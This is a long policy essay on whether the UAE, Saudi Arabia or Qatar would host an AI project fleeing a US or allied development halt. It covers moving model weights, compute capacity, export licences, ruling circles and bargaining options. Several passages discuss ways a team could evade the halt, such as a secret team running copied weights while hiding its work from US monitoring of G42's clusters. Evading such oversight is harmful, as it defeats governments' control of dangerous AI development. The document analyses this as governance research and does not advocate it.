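# Gulf monarchies as hosts for an AI project fleeing a US or allied halt

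## What the offer would be and who would decide

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula, rich from oil and gas, whose rulers are trying to make them centres of artificial intelligence. They buy American chips, build data centres for them, and own shares in the leading American AI companies. They also rely on the United States for their defence. That reliance would conflict with their AI ambitions if the US government, alone or with allies, imposed a halt, meaning a binding order or agreement that stops some or all advanced AI development. A company or team that wanted to carry on abroad (a fleeing project) would need a host state to give it premises, power, chips and legal cover. Would a Gulf monarchy agree to host such a project?

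No such offer is publicly known, and no Gulf government has said how it would respond to one. Any account of the terms and the decision-makers has to rest on public facts, such as who owns the data centres, who sits on the boards, and what the three governments have already given up to get chips.

### What would have to move

An AI project consists of model weights, staff, chips, electricity, money and a legal home. These travel at very different speeds.

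The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Even a very large model fits on a handful of disks and can cross a fast connection in hours. The project can move its money by bank transfer, and staff can quickly follow by plane if they are willing. The Gulf states have also simplified the paperwork. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, describes long-term residence visas that do not depend on an employer, full foreign ownership of companies in many sectors, and quick company formation.

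Leading AI companies rent much of their computing capacity on contracts that run for years. *Meet the father of Claude*, a note on the AI company Anthropic by the investment firm InterCapital, lists up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon under a ten-year agreement, about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips from 2027 to 2031, and a contract worth $15 billion a year for SpaceX's clusters, which either side can leave on 90 days' notice. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw; a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Little or none of that hardware could leave with the staff. According to official figures reported in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026), all the data centres in Saudi Arabia, for every purpose, had 467 megawatts of capacity in early 2026, less than a tenth of what the Amazon agreement covers.

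Alexander estimates that building more costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more per gigawatt. Another obstacle is that advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run leading models, fall under US export controls. A seller generally needs a US government licence to export them, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country. Even with the US government in favour, licensing took months. American and Gulf companies announced large chip purchases during President Trump's visit to the region in May 2025, but the first licences for Nvidia's high-end Blackwell chips came that November, for G42 and Humain, the state-backed national AI companies of the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Humain's chief executive posted photographs of the first arrivals in January 2026.

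New power stations in the Gulf take a few years to build, which Alexander considers much faster than in the United States. A monarchy can also redirect projects already under way. Abu Dhabi originally planned a 5.2-gigawatt solar plant to make hydrogen for export, but now intends most of its output for data centres.

A project could therefore move its people and model to the Gulf within a day but then wait years for enough hardware, unless it was already there.

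### Four forms of the offer

In a *relocation*, the project's staff and model weights move to the Gulf but its computing hardware stays behind, so the host must either take capacity away from other customers or buy more chips from abroad. The project also brings researchers, whom the Gulf is short of. The BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'* noted in 2025 that the region had produced no company comparable to OpenAI, Mistral or DeepSeek and lacked a large pool of research talent.

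In a *continuation*, a company that already runs a Gulf data centre keeps it running after the halt. No chip has to cross a border. The company merely fails to switch off. A great deal then depends on who operates the machines, and Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that this differs from site to site:

- At Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, G42 owns and pays for the site, while OpenAI and other American firms were to run the AI systems.
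- Amazon was to operate the cloud in the "AI Zone" it is building with Humain.
- Humain was to own and operate everything in a separate set of data centres with Nvidia chips.

Chavez adds that under a preliminary agreement between the US and the UAE, up to 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year would reportedly go to the Emirates, 400,000 of them to American firms operating there and 100,000 to G42. An American operator has headquarters, staff and bank accounts within reach of a US court. If the operator obeyed the halt, the host could continue the work only by taking over the machines. To continue the work itself, the operator would have to defy the US government while based in the US. Humain's own site would avoid both problems, but it would still need someone with a model worth running.

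A *purchase* would make a Gulf fund or state body the owner of the project. Gulf investors already hold minority stakes in the obvious candidates. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, co-led a $122 billion funding round at OpenAI, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026), and both MGX and Qatar's state fund have invested in Anthropic. Buying control would cost far more. Saudi Arabia paid $3 billion in January 2026 for 1.2 percent of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anthropic was seeking a valuation near a trillion dollars when it filed for a stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Abu Dhabi's largest fund manages roughly that much in total. A halt would presumably lower the price, because a company is worth less if it may not develop its product,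 and a buyer might want only one team or division. MGX has also raised nearly $50 billion from outside investors, according to Dina's *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (2026), and they might not want their money in a company that was evading a US order.

A *secret team* is a small group that arrives quietly with a copy of the weights and works on chips that somebody in the country already has. It asks the least of its host and could probably do the least: run and refine an existing model and perhaps use it for research, but hardly train a successor at the leading scale. G42's clusters in the UAE are an obvious place to work, but The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 had agreed by February 2026 to build a monitoring system that lets US officials check them for forbidden uses. A secret team would have to stay off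 those clusters or hide its work from the monitoring.

An offer can combine these forms. If a fund bought a company that had a data centre in the fund's own country, the deal would be both a purchase and a continuation.

### Who decides

Very few people would decide whether to host the project. In each state a ruler or crown prince has the last word, and the circle around him runs the national AI company, the funds that pay for it and much of the government. Alexander credits this concentration of power with the speed of the Gulf's move into AI, but notes that it can also lead to sudden reversals of policy and money wasted on a few men's misjudgements. A fleeing project might get approval within days, but it would have much less assurance that the approval would last.

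Most of the money is in sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. The Gulf's funds invest surplus oil and gas revenue in shares, property and companies, and together manage more than $5 trillion.

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, and Abu Dhabi is the one that matters most on AI. Its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, is also the federation's president. His brother, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser and chairs both G42 and MGX. Tahnoon also chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a fund of about $1 trillion, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026). He heads the emirate's council on AI as well. The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025) names eleven members of that council. Four of them, including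 Tahnoon, are also among the seven G42 board members listed in Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. Tahnoon would therefore judge the security risk of an offer while chairing G42, the company that would gain most if the offer were accepted.

Tahnoon does not control everything. In January 2026 Abu Dhabi moved ADQ, a $263 billion fund he chaired, into L'imad, a new fund under Crown Prince Khaled bin Mohamed, who is also vice chairman of the AI council. The order came from the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, which, according to The Circuit's *L'Imad takes over ADQ in shake-up of Abu Dhabi wealth funds*, oversees all the emirate's main funds. These include Mubadala, which owns part of G42 and helped to found MGX. G42's board includes the Americans Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Egon Durban of the private equity firm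 Silver Lake, so an offer that went through the board could hardly stay secret from the US government.

Riyadh has the shortest chain of command. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the prime minister, also chairs the Public Investment Fund (PIF), according to PIF (2026). The fund has about $900 billion. In May 2025 it set up Humain, which he also chairs, and nobody on Humain's board is in a position to overrule him. Humain lists its other directors as the ministers of communications and of the economy, two royal court advisers, the governor of PIF, the head of the state oil company Aramco, several other officials and fund managers, and one director from outside the Saudi state, a former chief executive of the American software company VMware. Zawya's *PIF and Aramco agree for Aramco to acquire a significant minority stake* reports that Aramco has signed non-binding terms for a minority stake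 in Humain, under which PIF would keep the majority.

Qatar puts more steps between the ruler and the company. The national AI company, Qai, is a subsidiary of the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), the sovereign wealth fund, according to the Government Communications Office's *Qatar launches Qai to power its global AI ambitions*. The emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, reconstituted QIA's board in March 2026, with Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed Al Thani as chairman and the ministers of finance, energy and commerce among its members (Doha News, *Qatar Amir issues decree to reshuffle Qatar Investment Authority board*, 2026). Above QIA is the Supreme Council for Economic Affairs and Investment, which the emir chairs. The deputy emir and the prime minister attended its April meeting (Zawya, *Qatar Amir chairs first meeting of Supreme Council*, 2026). Qai also has a shorter route to the top of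 government, since the website of Invest Qatar, the investment promotion agency, lists Qai's chairman, Abdulla Al Misnad, as head of the prime minister's executive office.

Qatar Investment Authority's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025), which describes the fund's governance, says that it invests on a purely financial basis, "without political considerations". It also says that the emir appoints the board and the chief executive and decides on any withdrawal by the government. Buying a project that was fleeing a US halt would be a political act at any price, and the emir would make the decision.

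The three states do not coordinate their AI policies, and Alexander thinks they may be competing. A project that one state turned away could try another. But more people may soon have to agree to host such a project. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority of the company to American firms, according to The Next Web's summary of a Bloomberg report, and Humain wants to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. An American majority at G42 could bring the UAE's national AI company under a halt that applied to US-owned firms.

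### What the Gulf gives and what it gets

Both companies are courting Americans because of a larger exchange between the Gulf monarchies and the United States. For decades the monarchies supplied oil in return for American protection. The BBC describes a shift towards a broader trade in energy, security and technology, in which Gulf states invest in the American economy and keep their distance from Chinese suppliers, and in return get chips as well as protection.

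The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. PIF's publicists put the fund's American investments at over $170 billion, about 40 percent of its foreign holdings, in a FARA filing (2025), which US law requires of foreign governments' agents. G42 has shown loyalty to the United States in more concrete ways: it removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its data centres, sold its holdings in Chinese firms such as ByteDance, and accepted monitoring of its clusters.

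Most of the permissions received in return are conditional, and the latest is temporary. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department moved the UAE into a more trusted export category, citing its status as a major defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. G42 can now buy advanced chips without a licence, but only until about April 2027 unless it changes its corporate structure. Saudi Arabia does not have that status. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock that G42 and Humain both want to stay within the American AI ecosystem and hope to use outside capital to do so.

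Critics also see a more private trade. The minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee report that officials and entities with ties to the UAE put half a billion dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the 2025 inauguration. They count at least ten later policy actions that benefited the Emirates, including chip access and arms deals. Both governments deny a connection, and the order of events does not prove one. But if the critics are right, an Emirati ruler dealing with a fleeing project could seek help in Washington through business ties to the Trump family as well as through the Commerce Department.

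That leaves a Gulf ruler with three possible answers. He could take the project in and gain the researchers and the model that his own company lacks. He could refuse if he thinks no single project is worth risking the chips, the investments and the military protection. Or he could bargain by telling the US government about the offer and naming what he wants for turning it down. Abu Dhabi, for example, might ask for chip access with no expiry date.

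## The case that a Gulf state would take the project in

A ruler inclined to accept might reason that his country has land, power and money, and is filling data centres with American chips, but has no team that can train a leading model. It has so far failed to attract one with money, but a halt would give such a team a reason to come. The team would bring its weights, and its American rivals would have to pause while it worked. He might conclude that his country could become a leading AI power within a few years, which it has little chance of doing with its own models.

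### Why the rulers want AI

The UAE started early. Alexander recounts that in 2017 it launched an AI strategy running to 2031 and appointed the world's first AI minister, which some people mocked as premature. Sheikh Tahnoon formed G42 in 2018, and a year later Abu Dhabi set up the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate university. Saudi Arabia created a state authority for data and AI in 2019. Humain took over some of the authority's projects in 2025 and later merged with Aramco's AI arm. Qatar published its plan for a knowledge-based economy in 2008 but launched Qai only in December 2025. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, puts the UAE well ahead of its neighbours, with Saudi Arabia second and Qatar third. The UAE's lead is only regional, since the studies AGSI cites rank it 32nd of 109 countries for AI maturity.

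One motive is economic. GPS Daily's *Oil rich UAE turns to AI to grease economy* describes a hope that AI will make up for lost oil income when demand declines. Income alone would be a poor reason to defy the United States, but Gulf rulers also want power. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that they value AI for strengthening their armed forces and intelligence services, and for the geopolitical influence it brings. A Saudi-based executive quoted in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) hoped that the region would become the "third epicenter" of AI, after the United States and China.

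Sheikh Tahnoon may value a leading AI project for more than its revenue. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) write in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, a *Foreign Policy* essay, that he is reportedly a "true believer" in the early arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every task. Someone who expects that within a few years would see the project as a chance to own part of the most important technology in history. Tahnoon also chairs the company that could house it.

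Gulf rulers also face less pressure at home to slow AI down. Alexander points out that data centres do not raise the subsidised electricity prices that Gulf households pay, and that political protest is rare. In the United States, communities have blocked or delayed data centres worth tens of billions of dollars. Job losses are a smaller worry for Gulf rulers too, because migrants hold from 78 percent (Oman) to 99 percent (Qatar) of private-sector jobs, and many of those who lost their work to AI would have to leave the country. But Alexander notes that Gulf citizens often hold clerical jobs in government, which AI also threatens. If voters' anger over jobs and power bills helped to bring about an American halt, a Gulf ruler would face little of that anger, though he would find it harder to dismiss fear of the technology itself.

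### What they have built

Abu Dhabi's plan is the largest. In May 2025 the presidents of the UAE and the United States unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus, whose 1-gigawatt first phase is called Stargate UAE. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as the largest such deployment outside the United States.

By December 2026 G42's data centre company, Khazna, had finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. It was starting to test the equipment in them and preparing the next phase. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported that Khazna was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate. The finished buildings account for only 4 percent of the campus's announced capacity, which is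 slow progress, but Khazna kept building through a war in which Iran named the site as a target.

The plan for the rest of the campus is uncertain. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report, based on six unnamed sources, that planners now want a network of smaller sites across the country, some of them underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. The change might help a fleeing project, since many small, hardened sites would probably be harder for outsiders to watch than one campus. Electricity is another constraint. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, writes that the full campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE uses today.

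Saudi Arabia aims to have 6.6 gigawatts within a decade, but so far it has much less. Humain told Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi business newspaper, that it was on schedule despite the war. Its partners on paper include xAI, for a 500-megawatt site, and Saudi Telecom, for up to a gigawatt. In January 2026 a state infrastructure fund provided $1.2 billion towards the first 250 megawatts. The most concrete step since then is a plan that Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, puts it at about 27,000 processors and up to 84 megawatts. Work was to begin in the last quarter of 2026, and the large deployments from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. Unless Humain broke that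 commitment, it would have at most 34 megawatts of the new capacity to offer anyone else.

Qatar has only just begun. Qai and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield formed a $20 billion joint venture in December 2025, which Alexander takes to imply several gigawatts. But in October 2026 Qai was installing only a first batch of processors, in a building owned by MEEZA, a Qatari data centre operator. The announcement, carried in Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026), did not include the size of the batch. Qai's chief operating officer said the company had put in the most advanced chips "compatible with the data centre infrastructure", which suggests the building limited how advanced the chips could be.

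The two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi could hold roughly 70,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is plenty for running and refining a model, but only a twenty-fifth of what Anthropic's agreement with Amazon covers. A leading company could therefore carry on in Abu Dhabi today, but only at a reduced scale. If the halt lasted for years, the host would have time to build more, provided it could still get chips.

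### What money has not bought

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar all train their own models. Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre, was among the strongest downloadable models in 2023. In 2025 MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, which specialises in step-by-step reasoning. They made its first version by further training Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. G42 also makes NANDA for Hindi speakers, who are among the largest migrant communities in the UAE. Saudi Arabia has ALLaM, an Arabic model that Humain took over from the state data authority, and Qatar has an Arabic model called Fanar.

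These models serve languages that the big American companies have neglected, and K2 Think showed that engineers in Abu Dhabi could get good reasoning out of a small model. But none of them has put a Gulf state at the front of the field. A country that builds on other developers' models also has to wait for them to release new ones.

The American analysts Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed a deal that would give Emirati companies only enough chips to train models "a generation behind the state of the art". The US rule of July 2026 does not include that limit and lets G42 buy chips freely for now. But training a leading model also takes people who know how to do it. G42 still has less talent and capacity than the largest American companies, according to Just Security.

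The UAE and Saudi Arabia have no general shortage of AI workers. Alexander cites an index that ranks both among the top 20 countries for AI talent, with a combined 1.1 percent of the world's AI workforce. In a Boston Consulting Group count of 208,000 international moves by skilled AI workers, the UAE attracted 6 percent, double its share in 2024 and the third highest of any country. Saudi Arabia attracted about 3 percent, with more than three arrivals for every departure.

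Most of the UAE's AI specialists, however, trained elsewhere. A workforce report cited by Just Security estimated that only about 15 percent of the country's AI talent was educated there, compared with over 50 percent in Singapore and Saudi Arabia, nearly 70 percent in the United States and over 90 percent in Israel. This is a rough measure, because a good researcher can train anywhere. But it shows how much the UAE depends on people choosing to come and stay, since it cannot yet rely on its own universities to replace them.

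A fleeing project would bring a team that already knows how to work together, which hiring people one at a time has failed to produce. A team that has trained a leading model knows which experiments failed, how to prepare the data and how to keep tens of thousands of chips running in sync, and little of that is in published papers. The project would also bring its model weights, which would be useful from the first day even if half the staff stayed behind. Gulf funds own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, but those shares do not give them a copy of the models.

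Abu Dhabi also has a university that could take in the researchers. Eric Xing, the president of MBZUAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was like "Bell Labs plus a university". A few dozen newcomers would hardly stand out there. But Xing also called the UAE a "strong island" of American alignment and presented MBZUAI as an embassy for American habits of open research. Sheltering people evading an American order would make that claim very hard to sustain.

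The skills gap might also reopen. Just Security expects the war to make it harder to attract and keep skilled people, and considers the UAE far more exposed than Israel, which can draw on local graduates. Researchers who had moved to escape a halt would have another reason to go home as soon as it ended. The host would therefore want its own copy of the weights and would want the researchers to train local staff quickly.

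### The pull of light regulation

Technology companies have moved to the Gulf before to escape American rules. Semafor reported in 2024 that many cryptocurrency firms left the United States because regulators there applied old laws to them case by case, while Dubai and Abu Dhabi welcomed the business. The UAE has special zones where start-ups can test new technology under relaxed rules. According to Courtney Powell of the venture capital firm 500 Global, the region could attract small AI companies in the same way.

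Powell also relayed a fellow investor's bolder suggestion that Saudi Arabia or the UAE create a zone without copyright, where AI companies could train models on books and music without fear of lawsuits. Powell did not endorse the idea, and Semafor found no indication that the UAE's leaders would entertain it. It is better evidence of what some investors wanted from the Gulf in 2024 than of what a Gulf government would agree to.

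Gulf states have lighter permitting than the United States and long experience of building power stations. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, notes that in 2024 US regulators vetoed Amazon's plan to expand a data centre with power from a nearby nuclear plant, and Meta reportedly gave up a site where a rare species of bee lived. Alexander adds that Gulf governments can pool data across institutions more freely than American ones can. Abu Dhabi already combines nearly a thousand public services in one app, and records on that scale would be valuable to an AI developer.

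A fleeing project would mainly need permission to continue, which any country outside the halt could grant. Light regulation would help it start sooner, but the cryptocurrency firms are not a close precedent, because they left to escape legal uncertainty and did not defy a direct order on a matter of national security by leaving.

### Leverage over the United States

Another argument for accepting is that hosting the project could give a Gulf state power over the United States. American critics of building AI in the Gulf have raised this possibility as a warning. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted a race to build superhuman AI. "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" he asked. He feared that a host government could steal the model weights or seize the machines, and that the threat alone would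 give it leverage over the United States. Two years later, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compared the essay's claims with events and noted that Stargate UAE was under construction.

In May 2025, just before President Trump's visit to the region, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that unlimited chip exports would create a second dependency like the one on Middle Eastern oil. The United States had spent half a century trying to free itself from that oil, they argued, while one president after another catered to the region's rulers. Winter-Levy argued again in TIME's *Trump is Rewriting How the U.S. Treats AI Chip Exports* that host states could use the computing power on their soil to shape American foreign policy. Transformer's report extends the argument to regulation, since the country that houses the machines has more say over copyright, safety rules and who may use the chips.

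The critics' argument depends on the host's physical control of the hardware. American companies place expensive machines in a country and come to rely on them. The host supplies the electricity and commands the police, and the companies cannot remove the machines quickly. An American president who wants to punish the host must consider what it could switch off.

A fleeing project would give the host a different kind of leverage, because the host could decide whether the project kept working. If a leading project continued in Abu Dhabi, American companies would soon ask why they had to stay paused, and the halt might not last long.

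But the comparison with oil has limits. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that no single country can capture computing power, because it depends on chips, software, energy and data centres together. A host can therefore apply some pressure, though far less than an oil embargo once did. The Gulf is strong in energy and increasingly in data centres, while the United States controls most of the chips and software. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy themselves thought the United States had more leverage in 2025, because China could not make enough advanced chips even for its own needs.

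The United States also has far more computing power than the Gulf. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group quoted by Alexander, estimated that the United States had around 15 gigawatts of AI computing capacity at the start of 2026. The 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi is little more than 1 percent of that. The full 5-gigawatt campus would be a third of it, but the same group expected American capacity to reach 50 gigawatts by 2028. For now, losing every AI data centre in the Gulf would barely affect the capacity available to the United States. The leverage a Gulf state would gain from hosting a fleeing project does not depend on computing capacity in the same way, but it would last only as long as the project stayed ahead of other countries' work.

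### Do they want the frontier or the income?

The case for accepting the project depends on the rulers wanting leading models of their own, but much of what their companies have done lately suggests a more modest aim. Just Security reports signs of weakening demand in the region for the most advanced chips, and says that most new deals apply existing technology. Aramco is working with IBM on industrial uses of AI, and G42 with the Spanish bank Santander on banking tools. Even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to stress applications over training new models. The UAE's minister for AI said his country would expand in a measured way and not build "blindly" ahead of demand. When Humain's executives went on a prominent Saudi podcast in May 2026, they offered ambitious plans but few specifics, and some listeners mocked them online.

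G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, supplied from the new campus (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026). G42 also offers foreign governments "digital embassies", which are data centres in the Gulf where the customer's own law applies to its data. These customers want a reliable supplier with a steady flow of chips. A fugitive project that put that supply at risk would threaten the whole business, and it might earn little itself, since many Western companies could not lawfully buy from it.

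The UAE also gets leading AI without breaking any rules. The Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration* describes plans to use a regional version of ChatGPT across the government. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed further agreements there in November 2026 on energy, investment and public services. If a halt stopped the development of new models but left existing ones in use, the UAE could keep those services. A fleeing project would then have to promise something much better than the models the government already had.

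Weak demand could also make a host more welcoming. An owner with empty data centres wants tenants, and a project that trains models could fill all the space on offer. The war has made that problem more pressing. Two Just Security contributors built a model of data centre costs and found that, before the war, a 100-megawatt site in the UAE took about 22 months to connect, only slightly less than the two years usual in the United States. In their model, a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs outside the computing equipment and a modest premium for war insurance would together push returns in the UAE below American ones. If ordinary customers stayed away for those reasons, a project with nowhere else to go might look attractive. But it would have to be able to pay, and a company under a halt might soon run short of revenue.

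Some rulers may want a leading team because they do not want to depend on American companies forever. Phenomenal World (2026) considers it uncertain whether the Gulf's alliance with Silicon Valley will become a source of growth or a serious vulnerability. But there are safer ways to reduce that dependence. MGX is backing a data centre near Paris whose main user will be Mistral, France's leading AI company, and Aramco has invested in the French quantum computing firm Pasqal. A stake in a French company would give Abu Dhabi less than its own team would, but it would not require confronting the United States.

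On this evidence, Qatar is the least likely of the three to want the project for its own sake. Qai sells computing services to businesses and has shown no sign of trying to lead. Saudi Arabia has larger ambitions, but its officials talk mostly about applications, and Humain has already promised most of its next deployment to an American customer. The case is strongest in Abu Dhabi, which has the most computing capacity already built and a decision-maker, Sheikh Tahnoon, who reportedly expects superhuman AI soon. If that report is right, the income from hosting might matter little to him. His expectation would also give him more reason than most to ask why the United States had ordered the halt, and whether he wanted what it feared on his own territory.

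## The cases for refusing and for bargaining with the offer

A ruler who shared the fears behind the halt could turn the project away for that reason alone. Whatever he thought of the dangers of AI, he might also refuse if his country depended on the United States for too much to risk a quarrel.

### Refusing because of dependence

Some of the clearest accounts of that dependence come from people who wanted to sell the Gulf more chips. Critics of the May 2025 deals feared that China would get the chips or use them remotely. Defenders replied that the sales would tie the region to American technology. Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) predicted in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the agreements would deepen Saudi and Emirati reliance on American hardware and software, provided the US government enforced strict security rules. They added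 that Huawei could not yet make enough AI chips to sell abroad, so American equipment would be in place before a Chinese competitor arrived. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made the same point in Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, saying "we got there first" with deals that China would have loved to make.

None of them was discussing a halt, but their argument implies that a ruler weighing the offer cannot easily turn his AI industry against American policy if he built it from American parts. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an analysis that covers the war with Iran, examines those parts one by one. Many projects still need American approval after they open. A local data centre keeps data inside the country, but the foreign company that runs it still answers to its own government. Gulf states have more choice of models, because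 they can adapt Chinese ones or buy from Mistral, though switching later costs money. Chavez calls the result "hybrid" sovereignty, because American firms often keep control of the cloud software and access to the chips. A host would therefore control the site but not everything a fleeing project needs to keep working.

AI is only one part of the Gulf monarchies' relationship with the United States, and perhaps not the most important part. *For the Gulf States, Investment in AI Is Partly About U.S. Protection* (2026) treats their AI spending as partly a way to keep the United States committed to the region's defence. If so, a ruler who hosted a fugitive project would give up the protection his AI spending was meant to secure. In *Gulf Foreign Policy Amid Escalation & Alliances*, a brief for the Emirati think tank Fiker Institute, Al-Jufairi (2026) calls US security guarantees "functionally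 irreplaceable in the near term".

The war seems to have strengthened the UAE's ties to the United States. In March 2026, while Iranian drones and missiles were striking the UAE, its ambassador in Washington wrote that the country's promised investments in America were on track and that it meant to speed them up. *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026) reports the letter and a remark by Sacks that Iran would hardly be bombing the country if the UAE's data centres were serving China.

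The case for refusing is that a Gulf ruler depends on the United States for too many things to risk losing its support, whatever the project is worth. He might find a substitute for any one of them, since China could sell him some chips and European firms could supply models, but he could not replace chips, air defence and access to Western finance all at once. Losing one would also make the others harder to keep, because investors would be slow to fund data centres that had neither new chips nor reliable protection.

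The people who describe the tie as strong weaken their own case by also explaining why an American president might hesitate to cut it. Fast Company's *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed or is it doomed to fail* (2025) quotes Sacks as warning that withholding chips would drive the Gulf states "into the arms of China". The Middle East Institute's *Why US should build data centers Dubai and Riyadh* predicts that China would quickly fill the space if the United States turned willing partners away. If so, a US government that cut off a host would also push it toward China.

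Leber (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, finds that economic ties with China make the Gulf monarchies less willing to side with the United States outside core security matters such as arms purchases. Al-Jufairi puts trade between China and the Gulf Cooperation Council, the bloc of six Gulf monarchies, at $297.9 billion in 2023, against about $80 billion with the United States. A ruler's response to the halt would depend largely on whether he saw it as a core security matter or as an American industrial policy he was supposed to enforce.

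American firms also depend on the Gulf for energy and capital to expand, a relationship CSIS calls "asymmetric interdependence". A halt would weaken the dependence on both sides. American companies that could no longer train new models would need less capacity abroad, and the models they supplied would stop improving while developers in countries outside the halt carried on. Gulf rulers tied themselves to the US while it led in AI, and those ties would weaken the longer the halt lasted.

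### Swing states and hedging

A ruler who noticed these limits might decide he could trade the offer for something. Two ideas from the study of international relations support that view.

In American elections, a swing state is one that either party could win. Cohen's essay for Goldman Sachs, *The rise of geopolitical swing states*, applies the term to countries that the United States and China would each try to win over or obstruct. One of Cohen's categories is countries with an unusual amount of capital and a willingness to spend it around the world, which describes the Gulf well. Cohen told NBC Los Angeles that countries with money to invest in AI faced a "binary" choice between the United States and China.

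In the newsletter essay *Swing vote of global AI competition*, Interconnected named Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar as the countries that could tip the contest. A year later, after President Trump's 2025 tour, Interconnected judged in *The Middle East swings to American AI* that they had chosen the American side, "at least for now". Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, defines a technological swing state more narrowly, as one with real technical and political capacity that cannot force rules on others. Its influence comes from flexibility and acting as a go-between.

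Such a state hedges. *Caught Between, Embedded Within* (Faheema, 2026), a working paper for a Singaporean school of international studies, defines hedging as managing uncertainty through parallel and sometimes conflicting policies. A hedging state works with one power on defence, trades with that power's rival and avoids a final commitment to either. Gulf rulers hedged long before the United States arrived. Faheema recounts that the Al Thani family of Qatar dealt with both the Ottoman Empire and Britain, and that some rulers flew the Ottoman flag while avoiding Ottoman taxes. A Gulf state could hedge in a similar way today by endorsing the halt in public and continuing to talk to the project in private.

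The habit extends to AI, where Al Majalla's *Could China gatecrash the US-Gulf AI wedding?* uses the phrase "technological hedging". Huawei still has a role in Saudi Arabia's 5G network, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* found that Abu Dhabi's public services app relied on a cloud run by the Chinese company Tencent. American pressure has reduced such links but not ended them. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged as the newest battleground* (2026) concludes that using chips as leverage against Chinese suppliers worked "only partially".

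But this body of work is about choosing between great powers. *The art of hedging* (Bakir and Al-Shamari, 2025) compares how Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE manoeuvre between the United States and China. A fleeing project is a company with no army and few places to go. It cannot defend its host or replace the chips that the host might lose, so a ruler could not turn to it for support against the United States as he might turn to China. He would only be hosting a project that the US government wanted to stop. China could change that by offering chips and diplomatic support in return for a copy of the model weights. The ruler could then bargain with both powers, but his dispute with the United States would be far more dangerous.

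### Three ways to bargain

The most direct way is for the ruler to *ask a price* for turning the project away, such as a firmer defence commitment.

The ruler could instead host the project only with US consent. American inspectors might be stationed in the data centre, and the team might be allowed to run its existing model or do safety research but not to train a successor. The US government might prefer this to the team settling somewhere it could not inspect. Accepting these terms would leave the host at little risk of punishment, but it would also give up most of what made the project valuable.

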